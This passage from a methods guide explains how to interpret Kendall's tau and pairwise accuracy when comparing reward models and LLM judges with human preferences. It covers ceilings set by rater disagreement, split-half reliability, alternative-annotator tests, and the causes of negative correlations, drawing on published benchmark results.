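These calculations make published taus easier to interpret. For example, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open reward models with rankings from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors pairs of things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. The website combined 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 users into Elo ratings for more than 7,000 items. Each reward model scored the same items as answers to the prompt "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

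The mean tau between a reward model and the crowd was 0.29, and the ten values ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. With this many items, chance can't explain even the lowest. The mean tau between two reward models was much higher, at 0.55. If ties were rare, these means correspond to agreement on just under 65% of pairs between a model and the crowd, and just under 78% between two models. Agreement among reward models is therefore poor evidence that they agree with people. The models may have learned the same habits from similar data or from the language models they were built on.

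Some of the disagreement with the crowd probably comes from how the comparison was set up. Visitors to the website saw pictures and could ask for more context. "Which do you rank higher?" is also a vaguer question than which thing is the greatest ever. The users weren't a representative sample. Some items had appeared in only six comparisons and others in thousands, so parts of the crowd's ranking are unreliable.

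Tau also doesn't show where two rankings differ, and a few dozen misplaced items barely change a tau computed over thousands, however serious the errors are. The crowd ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. "Human sexual activity" was 45th for the crowd and 5,913th for the models, and "Black people" was about 200th for the crowd and 6,591st for the models. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful content may have taught the models to avoid such terms in any context.

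### Restriction of range

Christian and colleagues also computed tau separately for the crowd's 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked items. The values were 0.19 and 0.08, both well below the overall 0.29. Such drops are common when a test includes only items of similar rank, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. Items that people rank close together are harder to order, and selecting the top 100 removes the easy comparisons between very popular and very unpopular items.

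The effect can be large. Suppose people rank eight responses from 1 to 8, and a model ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. The model gets 4 of the 28 pairs wrong, so tau is 0.71. Among the top four responses alone, the same model gets 2 of the 6 pairs wrong, and tau falls to 0.33.

Both groups have 100 items, so the number of items doesn't explain the difference between 0.19 and 0.08. Christian and colleagues take it as a sign that reward models distinguish better among things people like than among things they dislike. This fits their finding that the models' scores are more spread out at the top. But the difference is only 0.11, and for a single model that ranked both groups at random, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.10. Averaging over ten models reduces this noise, but the models resemble one another, which limits the reduction.

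Restriction of range makes it risky to compare taus from different tests. A reward model usually has a higher tau on responses from a mix of weak and strong language models than on four responses from the same strong one. If the reward model's job is to choose among responses from one language model, the lower tau is the relevant one. To compare two reward models, a tester should use the same responses for both.

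### Judging how well responses follow instructions

*IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark by Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), has 842 instructions, with about seven responses to each. All the responses to an instruction come from a single language model, which keeps differences in writing style from influencing the ranking. Annotators checked every response against a list of requirements, such as a word limit or a point of view. One response ranks above another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more.

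This rule leaves many pairs without an order. If one response keeps to the word limit but uses the wrong point of view, and another does the reverse, neither ranks above the other. After annotators also removed ambiguous cases, about 11 ordered pairs per instruction remained on average, roughly half of all possible pairs. The reference is therefore a partial ranking, and it reflects how well responses follow instructions, which may differ from how much people like them.

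Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges, both LLM judges and reward models, and computed tau-b for each instruction. Some judges marked each requirement as met or not, and their score for a response was the share it met. Judges also assessed the responses as a whole, either by comparing them in pairs or by scoring them. The best and weakest results were:

| Method | Best judge | Weakest judge |
|---|---|---|
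| Checking each requirement | Gemini-3-Pro, 0.609 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.089 |
| Assessing whole responses | Gemini-3-Flash, 0.513 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.000 |

People who had not helped build the benchmark scored 0.755 when they checked each requirement. Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash are no longer Google's newest models, so current judges may come closer to that figure. The best dedicated reward model reached only 0.133. These models could only assess whole responses, and they had learned general preferences, which may have little to do with whether a response kept to 100 words. Judges also did worse on responses from stronger language models. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the responses' higher quality and lower variation, which is a case of restriction of range.

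Scoring responses by checking requirements makes ties likely, because an instruction has only about five requirements, so a response can get only a few different scores. If a lenient judge marks every requirement as met, all the responses tie and tau-b is undefined. This is a real risk here because most judges were much worse at spotting a broken requirement than at confirming one that was met.

The averages also depend on a small group of instructions. Of the 247 instructions with a system prompt (a standing order from whoever deploys the model), 50 came from a test in which the system prompt often conflicts with the user's request. Most judges scored below zero on these 50 because they tended to favour responses that obeyed the user (a later section deals with negative values). When GLM-4.6 assessed whole responses, for example, its mean tau-b was −0.568 on these 50 and 0.189 on all 247.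 Without the 50, its mean would be about 0.38, slightly above its 0.359 on ordinary single-turn instructions. Its low average therefore comes mostly from this one failure, and it doesn't seem to have trouble with system prompts in general.

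## How high the score could be, given that people disagree

If, on average, 65% of people prefer the more popular response in a pair, a reward model that knows nothing about the individual rater can pick the rater's preferred response at most 65% of the time. A score of 62% is then close to the maximum, though it is not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Testers call this maximum the ceiling, and they need to estimate it before they can tell whether a score is good.

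### The ceiling for predicting individual raters

If a share p of people prefer the more popular of two responses, a model that gives everyone the same answer agrees with a share p of raters when it picks that response and 1 − p when it picks the other. Its accuracy on that pair therefore can't exceed p.

Two people chosen at random agree if they both prefer the more popular response, which has probability p², or if they both prefer the other, which has probability (1 − p)²:

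| Share who prefer the more popular response (p, the ceiling) | How often two random people agree (p² + (1 − p)²) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

If 75% of people prefer the same response in each pair, a model that always picks the popular response will agree with a randomly chosen person 75% of the time. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 62.5% of the time, because each picks the unpopular response a quarter of the time. A model that agrees with raters more often than they agree with each other therefore doesn't necessarily have superhuman insight.

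Researchers have often treated agreement between raters as the highest score a model can reach. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared automatic classifiers with people who had labelled tweets in 13 languages, and proposed agreement between raters as an approximate upper bound on a classifier's performance. The table shows why a classifier that has learned the most common answer can exceed that bound.

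Over many pairs, the ceiling is the average of p. Every pair in the running example splits the raters 3 to 2, so the best possible score is 18 of the 30 judgements, or 0.60, which the ranking A C B D achieves. Model M matches 17, or 0.57. Guessing would match 15 on average, so M is two-thirds of the way from chance to the ceiling. (If the majority's preferences run in a circle, the ceiling for a ranking is lower than the average of p.)

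A model that tailors its ranking to each rater can do better. If it ranked the responses D C B A for raters 4 and 5 and A B C D for the others, it would match 29 of the 30 judgements.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few raters

In practice, a tester doesn't know p and has only a few raters' choices. The share of those raters who sided with the majority overestimates the ceiling. If five raters choose by tossing coins, the larger side has 3.4 of them on average, which gives an estimate of 69% when the true ceiling is 50%. The 0.60 in the example is a ceiling for those 30 judgements only, and isn't evidence that any model could predict 60% of new raters' judgements.

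The rate at which two raters agree is a better starting point because small samples don't inflate it. If five raters split 3–2, the majority forms three agreeing pairs and the minority forms one, so 4 of the 10 pairs agree. That rate, 0.40, is lower than the 0.50 expected from coin tosses, so the split is no evidence of a shared preference.

If the average agreement, a, is above 0.5, the ceiling lies between

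a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The ceiling is at its upper limit when every pair of responses divides people in the same proportion, and at its lower limit when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. Suppose a = 0.625. If every pair splits people 75 to 25, the ceiling is 0.75. If people are unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and split 50 to 50 on the others, the ceiling is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Real data will usually fall between the two.

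For Kendall's tau, if the average between two raters is t, the highest average a model could have with individual raters is between t and √t. In the study of mental-health responses described earlier, an AI assessor's mean tau with a person was 0.54, the same as between two people. The highest possible mean could have been as much as √0.54 ≈ 0.73, so an assessor that does as well as a typical person may still be able to improve a lot.

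Many papers report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters choose between two responses and pick the first about as often as the second, alpha is roughly 2a − 1, where a is the proportion of the time two raters agree. An alpha of 0.28 then means that raters agree 64% of the time and that the ceiling on a model's pairwise accuracy is between 0.64 and 0.76. Estimates of agreement are uncertain too, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends publishing confidence intervals and examining where raters disagree.

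With an estimate of the ceiling, a tester can work out how much of the attainable improvement over guessing a model has achieved:

(accuracy − 0.5) / (ceiling − 0.5).

If a model's accuracy is 0.62 and the ceiling is 0.65, the model achieves 0.12 / 0.15 = 80% of the possible improvement over chance (0.5). If the ceiling were 0.75, it would achieve only 48%. Because the result is so sensitive to the ceiling, a tester should calculate it for both ends of the ceiling's plausible range and publish the raw accuracy as well.

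### Individual choices and the crowd's order in CoVal

The criteria for scoring responses in *CoVal* (Hitzig et al., January 2026) came from participants in OpenAI's study of its Model Spec. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and they could add their own. For a question about universal basic income, for instance, people wanted the model to cite evidence from real trials and give both sides.

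After cleaning the data, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset. CoVal-full keeps all the criteria, about 15 per prompt, including some that contradict each other. CoVal-core keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt. A response's core score is the share of these it meets. Its full score is the sum of the average ratings of the criteria it meets, with more weight on criteria that more people rated, divided by the highest achievable total.

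Participants had written the criteria after seeing the original responses, so the main test used new responses. It covered 140 prompts and 982 people, 685 returning and 297 new. For each prompt, they ranked the crowd's favourite response from the first study and two rewrites of it by a language model. One rewrite incorporated up to three criteria, and the other aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

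The researchers reported accuracies, which convert to tau as follows if we ignore ties:

| What the scores had to predict | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, core | Tau, full | Tau, core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual raters' choices, new responses | just over 0.60 | just over 0.60 | just over 0.20 | just over 0.20 |
| Crowd's order, new responses | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Crowd's order, original four responses | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

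The accuracy for individuals was similar among returning and new participants, so the criteria weren't useful only for predicting the people who wrote them.

Some arithmetic shows why the scores match the crowd better than they match individuals. Suppose that the scores agree with the crowd on a share q of pairs, and that a share p of raters side with the crowd on each pair. The scores match an individual when both side with the crowd or when neither does:

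accuracy for individuals = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

With q = 0.75 and p = 0.74, this gives 0.555 + 0.065 = 0.62. The published figures are about what we would expect if roughly three-quarters of raters agreed with the majority on a typical pair. Three-quarters is a rough estimate, and probably a little high, because majorities vary and the scores are likely to do best where the majority is large.

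If p is about 0.74, the ceiling for individual choices is also about 0.74, and CoVal's scores are about halfway from chance to that ceiling. Two raters would agree with each other about 62% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues plot agreement between raters as a dotted line beside their results. Such a line marks a typical person's score, which a good model could exceed.

The same reasoning helps interpret the 80% agreement in OpenAI's Model Spec study. If that figure were a share of individual judgements, people would have to side with the majority at least 80% of the time, which seems high for prompts chosen because people might disagree about them.

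The scores did worse on the original responses, even though people had written the criteria while looking at those responses. The researchers caution against a direct comparison because the four original responses had a wider range of scores than the three new ones. But a wider range normally makes responses easier to order. A more likely explanation is that the original responses were written to express different opinions, which divide people, while the new ones were rewrites that mostly improved a single response.

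The design of the new test may also have raised agreement, because every prompt had the same three kinds of response: an original, a general rewrite and a rewrite based on criteria. If people usually preferred the rewrites to the original, and the rewrite based on criteria usually scored highest, the scores would often match people's preferences even if they were poor at comparing responses in general. A useful baseline would be a fixed rule that always ranks the rewrite based on criteria first, the general rewrite second and the original last.

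Hitzig and colleagues found that a response with a larger lead in score was more likely to win. The trend was statistically significant for both versions of the criteria, and small leads predicted choices only slightly better than chance. The ceiling may also explain part of this trend, because a response that meets many more of the crowd's criteria will probably win by a larger majority, which raises the ceiling for that pair. A tester could check this by measuring agreement between raters separately for small and large leads.

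### How consistent people are with themselves

Disagreement between people doesn't limit the score of a model that adapts to each user, but a person's own inconsistency does. Testers measure this as self-consistency, the agreement between a person's two judgements of the same responses. In the Twitter study, annotators almost always agreed with themselves more than with each other.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured how consistent people were with themselves and used the result as a benchmark for simulated users. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in a preference study two years earlier. In each of four trials, a participant talked with four models, then ranked the four conversations and separately rated each one from 0 to 100. The mean tau between the participant's direct ranking and the ranking implied by their ratings was 0.57. If ties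 were rare, people contradicted themselves on about one pair in five within a single sitting.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and self-described values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Mean tau | Same first choice |
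|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |

The better simulation matched people on about 61% of pairs, well below the roughly 78% for their own ratings. We can't tell how it compares with another person's judgement, because no two people ranked the same four conversations. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a newer one might do better.

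Despite these poor individual predictions, the simulations recovered the models' overall popularity almost perfectly. Scores fitted to the simulated rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with scores fitted to the human ones. However, there were only four models, and the version that read people's conversations put the top two in the wrong order. Many of GPT-4o's errors didn't depend on which model it was judging, so they cancelled out. For example, when it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model it was shown best in 44.9% of trials and the last in only 7.2%. Because the researchers had randomised the order, this bias affected all four models equally.

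A perfect predictor could exceed self-consistency, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a ceiling. Random errors in both a person's ratings and their ranking lower self-consistency, while a model's score is affected by the errors in only one of them. If the two were equally noisy and their errors were independent, the ceiling could be as high as √0.57, or about 0.75.

However, the errors probably weren't independent, because participants gave both judgements in one sitting and could remember the first. Waiting longer between judgements reduces this problem. In the study of stored user information described earlier, people who judged the same pairs again after three days made the same choice 68% of the time. The formula for agreement between raters also applies to repeated judgements by one person, and gives a ceiling between 0.68 and 0.80 here.

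### Split-half reliability

If the target is the group's order, the ceiling depends on how accurate the reference ranking is. When a population splits 60 to 40 on every pair, the majority of five raters picks the less popular response 32% of the time, as the earlier table of error rates shows. A model that always picks the response most people prefer would therefore match the reference on only 68% of pairs. With 25 raters per pair, it would match about 85%.

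Split-half reliability is a way to measure how much a reference ranking depends on who happened to be in the panel:

1. Divide the raters at random into two halves.
2. Form a reference ranking from each half.
3. Compute the agreement between the two rankings.
4. Repeat this with many random divisions, and average the results.

We can try this on the example by leaving out rater 3 so that the panel divides evenly. No division then puts the responses in the same order in both halves. If raters 1 and 2 are in one half and raters 4 and 5 are in the other, the halves produce opposite rankings. In any other division, each half has one rater who prefers A B C D and one who prefers D C B A, so all four responses tie.

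Agreement between halves tends to be lower than the ceiling, for two reasons. Each half has only half as many raters as the full panel, and both halves contain error, whereas an ideal model would contain none. When the measure is a correlation between the halves' average scores, r, the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for the smaller panels:

reliability of the full panel = 2r / (1 + r).

If r = 0.70, the reliability is 1.4 / 1.7 = 0.82. The ideal model's correlation with the full panel would be the square root of 0.82, or 0.91. These corrections apply to correlations between scores, so a tester shouldn't use them on tau or pairwise accuracy.

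### A model's accuracy as a number of people

A score is also easier to interpret if we know how many people it would take to match it. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for models that predict which plant-based products people would find most similar to the animal products they imitate. The benchmark has 215 products in 24 categories, such as burgers and yogurt, and compares products within each category, for a total of 935 pairs. The reference ranking comes from more than 21,000 human evaluations.

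Tasters agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.077. The researchers calculated how often individual tasters, small panels and the best model ordered pairs of products correctly:

| Comparison | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| One taster against another | 0.547 |
| Median taster against the panel's average | 0.650 |
| Panel of three against the panel's average | 0.685 |
| Panel of five against the panel's average | 0.725 |
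| Best model, on the pairs that tasters rated | 0.661 |
| Best model, on all 935 pairs | 0.683 |

Tasters match the panel's average more often than they match one another because averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings. Comparing a model's 0.661 against that average with the 0.547 between two tasters would therefore make the model look far better than people. The fair comparison is with 0.650, a typical taster's score against the same average.

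Thomas and colleagues conclude that their best model, which combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model trained on product features, did about as well as a panel of two tasters. But they compared the model's score of 0.683 on all pairs with human scores that cover only pairs a taster had rated. On those pairs, the model did only slightly better than one taster. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy ran from 0.604 to 0.716, so it could be worse than a typical taster or better than a panel of three.

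The researchers report a split-half reliability of 0.825 for the panel and treat it as an approximate ceiling for accuracy. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, for the reasons above. Split-half reliability is also usually a correlation, which isn't on the same scale as accuracy. If 0.825 is the full panel's reliability as a correlation and the scores are roughly normally distributed, an ideal model would match the panel on about 86% of pairs.

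### Whether a model can replace a rater

A model can be far from the ceiling and still be as useful as hiring another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding whether an LLM judge can replace human raters. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining raters agree with the model and how many agree with the rater who was set aside.
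3. Find the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. The researchers allowed 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

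They also prove that a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score in step 3, just as it would reach the ceiling for predicting individuals.

At least one LLM passed the test on nine of the ten datasets, given a suitable prompting method. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations, no model passed when prompted without examples. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of experts on 68% of items, while two experts agreed with each other on 66%. But a majority is easier to match than an individual, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o was as good as an expert. The dataset was also small, with three experts and 120 items, so failing the test is only weak evidence that the models were worse than the experts.

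When raters disagree enough, even two models with opposite rankings can pass. In the example, if rater 1 is set aside, two of the remaining raters prefer A to D and two prefer D to A, so model M, model N and rater 1 each agree with two people. If rater 4 is set aside instead, three of the others prefer A and one prefers D, so M agrees with three people, while N and rater 4 agree with one each. For every other pair and rater too, neither model does worse than the person it would replace. Both models would therefore pass if these votes recurred over enough prompts.

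The test also requires the same people to rate all the items, which is impractical when many raters each judge only a few responses. Its successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), drops this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the researchers can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

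The test was checked on a set of images with known labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works on questions with right answers, but it can't show that the test works as well on preferences.

Across 20 datasets, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompting method and in 95 when each model used its best method. Trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. On the preference dataset MultiPref, the human raters had an alpha of 0.28. Replacing one of their answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.33, so the model agreed with the raters more than a typical rater did.

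On most of the other preference datasets, alpha was below 0.2, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend for using the test. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. The five raters in the example agree less often than they would by chance, so their alpha is well below 0.2. A tester would need to find out why they disagree before replacing any of them.

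## What a negative correlation indicates

Model N has a tau of −0.67 with the reference ranking. A negative tau means that the model reverses more pairs than it matches. Tau alone isn't enough to identify the cause, which may be a mistake in the tester's spreadsheet.

A strongly negative tau is more informative than one near zero. A tau of −0.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 25%, so anyone who took the opposite of each of the model's choices would be right 75% of the time, just as with a model whose tau is +0.5. A model with a tau of zero is right half the time whether or not the tester reverses its choices. (An average of zero can also hide a model that matches people perfectly on half the prompts and reverses them on the other half. The standard deviation of its per-prompt taus would be about 1, compared with 0.49 for guessing among four responses.)

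Reversing the model's ranking is only safe if the tester knows what caused the negative correlation and expects the same cause to apply to new prompts. It makes sense to start with the causes that are easiest to check.

### Reversed scales

Correlating ranks with scores can reverse the sign of tau, because the best response usually has rank 1 but the highest score. Suppose a tester records the reference ranking as A = 1, C = 2, B = 3 and D = 4, and model M's scores as 2.1 for A, 1.4 for B, 0.3 for C and −0.8 for D. Software that correlates the two columns will return −0.67, although M's true tau is +0.67. This wrong value for M is the same as the correct value for N, so the tester can't detect the error from the value alone.

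A good check is to run the reference ranking through the same code as if it were a model's output, which should give exactly +1. Working out two or three prompts by hand will catch mistakes in how the model's own scores were entered.

If only some of the data have a reversed scale, the average tau may stay positive. A model with a true mean tau of 0.40 would appear to have 0.20 if a quarter of the prompts were reversed. Rubrics can cause this when a high score is bad on one item and good on the others. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had language models rate school lessons. On the item for imprecise mathematical language, a 3 meant imprecision in most or all of the segment, and they reversed that item before making any comparisons.

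The sign of a correlation depends on the direction of the measure, which is easy to forget. Perplexity, a common measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, rises as the mean log-probability per token falls. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found a Spearman correlation of −0.23 between perplexity and people's ratings of how effective short stories were. Ranking the same stories by mean log-probability would give +0.23. The result therefore shows weak agreement between people's ratings and a ranking by likelihood, though it would disappoint someone who hoped that unpredictable stories would please readers.

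The method used to merge several rankings can also produce a negative correlation. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer each question and then rank all six anonymous answers, including their own. They merged the six rankings with each of eight voting rules and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's leaderboard. On 100 creative-writing prompts, seven of the rules had mean taus between 0.30 and 0.42. The eighth, instant-runoff voting, had a mean tau of −0.15, more than four standard errors below zero.

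All eight rules used the same rankings, so the judges' tastes can't explain the difference. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the model with the fewest first places, so the first model removed should come last. Code that listed the models in order of removal would reverse the ranking. Ties could also be the cause. With only six voters, several models will often share the fewest first places, and a tie-break that always removed the first model on a list could badly distort the order.

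A simple reversal doesn't fit all the results, since the same rule had a positive reported mean of 0.464 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But that figure can't be right either, because the quartiles and maximum in the same column allow a mean of at most 0.40. Anyone who wanted to use the rule would have to check the code.

### Chance

A random ranking of four responses has a negative tau 37.5% of the time, so a negative value on one prompt is hardly worth investigating. Even a fairly good model will have negative values on many prompts. The model in the earlier example had a mean tau of 0.33 over 100 prompts, but its tau was negative on 20 of them.

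With a standard error of 0.05, a mean of −0.20 over 100 independent prompts is too low to attribute to guessing. But if the 100 prompts were 25 questions, each in four similar wordings, the standard error could be close to 0.10, and the same mean would be much weaker evidence against guessing.

Testers can also find negative values by chance if they check enough topics. Suppose a model guesses at random on 200 prompts, and the tester divides them into 20 topics of ten. On average, the lowest mean tau among the topics will be about −0.29. Before trying to explain why the model disagrees with people on that topic, the tester should collect new prompts on it and see whether the value stays negative.

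Gao and colleagues report that tau varied from question to question. On a set of general questions GPT-4 had written, the ranking merged by Kemeny's rule had a mean tau of 0.36 but a lowest value of −0.47, which means it matched only 4 of the 15 pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku, judging alone, had a mean of 0.09 and a lowest value of −0.73. Its tau was −0.13 or lower on at least a quarter of the questions.

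These values need no special explanation. The standard deviation of tau is 0.35 for random rankings of six responses, and it was between 0.32 and 0.39 for the judges and voting rules on these questions. With that much variation around a low mean, many values will fall below zero. Haiku's mean was slightly negative on two of the other datasets (−0.02 and −0.05), but within 1.3 standard errors of zero on both.

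Results on single questions are also hard to interpret because the human reference in this study was the leaderboard's order of the six models, and nobody voted on these particular answers. When a model near the top of the leaderboard gives a poor answer, a judge that ranks that answer last is probably right, but the judge's tau falls. Averaging over questions removes much of this noise. On creative writing, Kemeny's rule had a mean tau of 0.42 per prompt. When the researchers averaged its rankings over all the prompts, its tau with the leaderboard was 0.87, which means that 14 of the 15 pairs of models were in the same order.

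Some of the most strongly negative results come from small categories. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces a creative writing benchmark with 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts for creativity and style, and the researchers kept pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. One reward model, AceMath-7B, agreed with the annotators on only 18.2% of the pairs of Chinese poems, a tau of −0.64.

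Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, so the category probably has only 11 pairs, and 18.2% would be 2 out of 11. Random guessing would score that low or lower 3.3% of the time. The table has 112 combinations of model, language and genre, so three or four results this unlikely could occur even if every model guessed. Another reward model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, scored 81.8% on the same poems, or 9 out of 11.

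AceMath-7B also scored 21.7% on English scripts, probably 5 out of 23, which is harder to put down to luck. But its scores on English texts are identical to Skywork-Gemma-2-27B's in seven of the eight genres. Two different models would almost never match that closely, so one row was probably copied by mistake, and the 21.7% can't be used as evidence about either model until someone corrects the table.

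### Selection

The way a tester chooses responses can make an unrelated model look opposed to people. Suppose that people and a model each score responses from 1 to 3, and that all nine combinations of scores occur once. The two sets of scores are unrelated, and tau is 0. Now suppose the tester drops the weakest responses by keeping only those whose two scores add up to 4 or more:

| Human score | Model scores kept | Model scores dropped |
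|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | none |

The six remaining responses make 15 pairs. One is concordant, six are discordant, and eight are ties, four in the human scores and four in the model's. Each side therefore orders 11 pairs, and

tau-b = (1 − 6) / √(11 × 11) = −0.45.

The filter created the disagreement without changing any scores, because a response that either people or the model scored low could stay in the test only if the other scored it high. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It differs from restriction of range, which weakens a correlation but doesn't normally reverse it.

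Benchmarks made from pairs that earlier models got wrong have a similar effect. Suppose an old reward model is right on 700 of 1,000 pairs, and a tester keeps the other 300 as a "hard" test set. The old model's tau on that set is −1. Suppose a new model is also right on 700 of the 1,000 pairs and agrees with the old one on 800. The models disagree on the other 200, and because they are equally accurate overall, each is right on 100 of those. The new model is therefore right on 100 of the 300 hard pairs, for a tau of −0.33, although its tau on all 1,000 pairs is +0.40.

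A model that behaves very differently from the old one would do better on this set even if it were no more accurate overall. The tester can check for selection by finding out how the responses were chosen and scoring the model on an unfiltered random sample. If the correlation is negative only on the filtered set, the filter is the likely cause.

Not every hard test set has this problem. *Beyond Correctness* removed responses with grammatical or factual errors so that models couldn't use those errors to identify the better text. Removing a useful clue moves a model's accuracy towards 50%, and the four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7%. Three reward models that wrote out their reasoning first averaged about 65%, and the best of them reached 81.8% in English, so the remaining preferences were at least partly predictable.

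### Features that people and models value differently

A negative tau may mean that the model favours a feature that people dislike. The reward model in the earlier length example had a tau of +0.74 on pairs where raters preferred the longer response, but −0.42 on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. If the test consisted of requests for one-sentence answers, where people usually prefer brevity, the same model could easily have a negative tau overall.

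*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested several such features by altering responses and comparing how often models and people preferred the altered version. Reward models differed most from people on vague answers and answers full of jargon. What the researchers call miscalibration was above 50% for both, compared with about 15% for answers with more structure, such as lists. LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. If miscalibration is the share of pairs on which a model and people disagree, a test containing only pairs that differ in jargon would give these reward models a negative tau.

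The simplest check is to compare only responses that are alike in the suspect feature, such as pairs within 10% of each other in length. If there are too few, Kendall's partial tau gives a rough estimate of the agreement that remains after allowing for the feature:

partial tau = (t_MP − t_ML × t_PL) / √((1 − t_ML²) × (1 − t_PL²)),

where t_MP is the tau between the model and people, t_ML is the tau between the model and length, and t_PL is the tau between people and length. Suppose these are −0.30, 0.70 and −0.50. The partial tau is (−0.30 + 0.35) / 0.62 = 0.08. Length accounts for essentially all the disagreement, and the model has almost no other useful information about these people's preferences.

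Style can work in the same way as length. Tutone and colleagues asked people and an LLM judge to score 100 stories by human authors and 100 by language models on 11 qualities, without saying who had written them. People scored the two groups similarly on most qualities, whereas the judge gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11. For surprise, the averages even pointed in opposite directions:

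| Surprise, from 1 to 5 | Human-written stories | AI-written stories |
|---|---|---|
| People's average | 3.20 | 3.07 |
| LLM judge's average | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The gap in people's scores could be chance (p = 0.27), so this isn't firm evidence of opposite tastes. Among the human-written stories, where a preference for AI prose can't affect the order much, tau-b between the judge's scores and people's was positive for every quality, ranging from 0.01 for surprise to 0.31 for elaboration, with 0.23 for creativity. The judge gave every AI-written story a 5 for creativity, so tau-b for creativity is undefined among those stories.

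Weak agreement seems to be more common than reversal when LLMs judge creative work. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), the highest correlation between an LLM's ratings and people's was 0.234, and judges sometimes contradicted themselves when only the phrasing of a solution changed. In one test on creative writing, only 3 of 300 texts counted as creative, which required a score of at least 4 for both logic and originality. A judge that rejects nearly every text is about as little help in telling them apart as one that gives every story a 5.

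### References from different people

A model learns the preferences of the people in its training data, who may have different tastes from the people behind the reference ranking. If a model were trained only on data from raters 4 and 5, and the training worked as intended, it would probably rank the responses as model N does and reverse most of the reference ranking.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) provides a milder case from creative writing. An LLM judge scored passages for novelty and for "pragmaticality" (roughly, whether the wording works in its context). Expert writers and a crowd both tended to prefer passages with higher novelty scores. The crowd also tended to prefer passages with higher pragmaticality scores, but those scores did not predict the experts' preferences (p = 0.83). The researchers suggest that the two groups may differ in which expressions they recognise as awkward.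 A tester who had only the experts' choices might conclude that the pragmaticality scores were worthless, even though they were related to the crowd's preferences.

To check this explanation, the tester can score the model against new judgements from the kind of people who supplied its training data. If tau is clearly positive with them and negative with the reference, the two groups' preferences probably differ. The tester can also compute tau between the two groups' rankings of the same responses. If it is high, a difference between the groups can't explain much. If a laboratory doesn't disclose who its raters were, the tester can't do either check.

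### Conflicting criteria

If none of these explanations holds, the model may be applying a standard that conflicts with the reference. Hardy and Kim looked for such a conflict by comparing language models' ratings of teaching with both experts' ratings and how much pupils learned.

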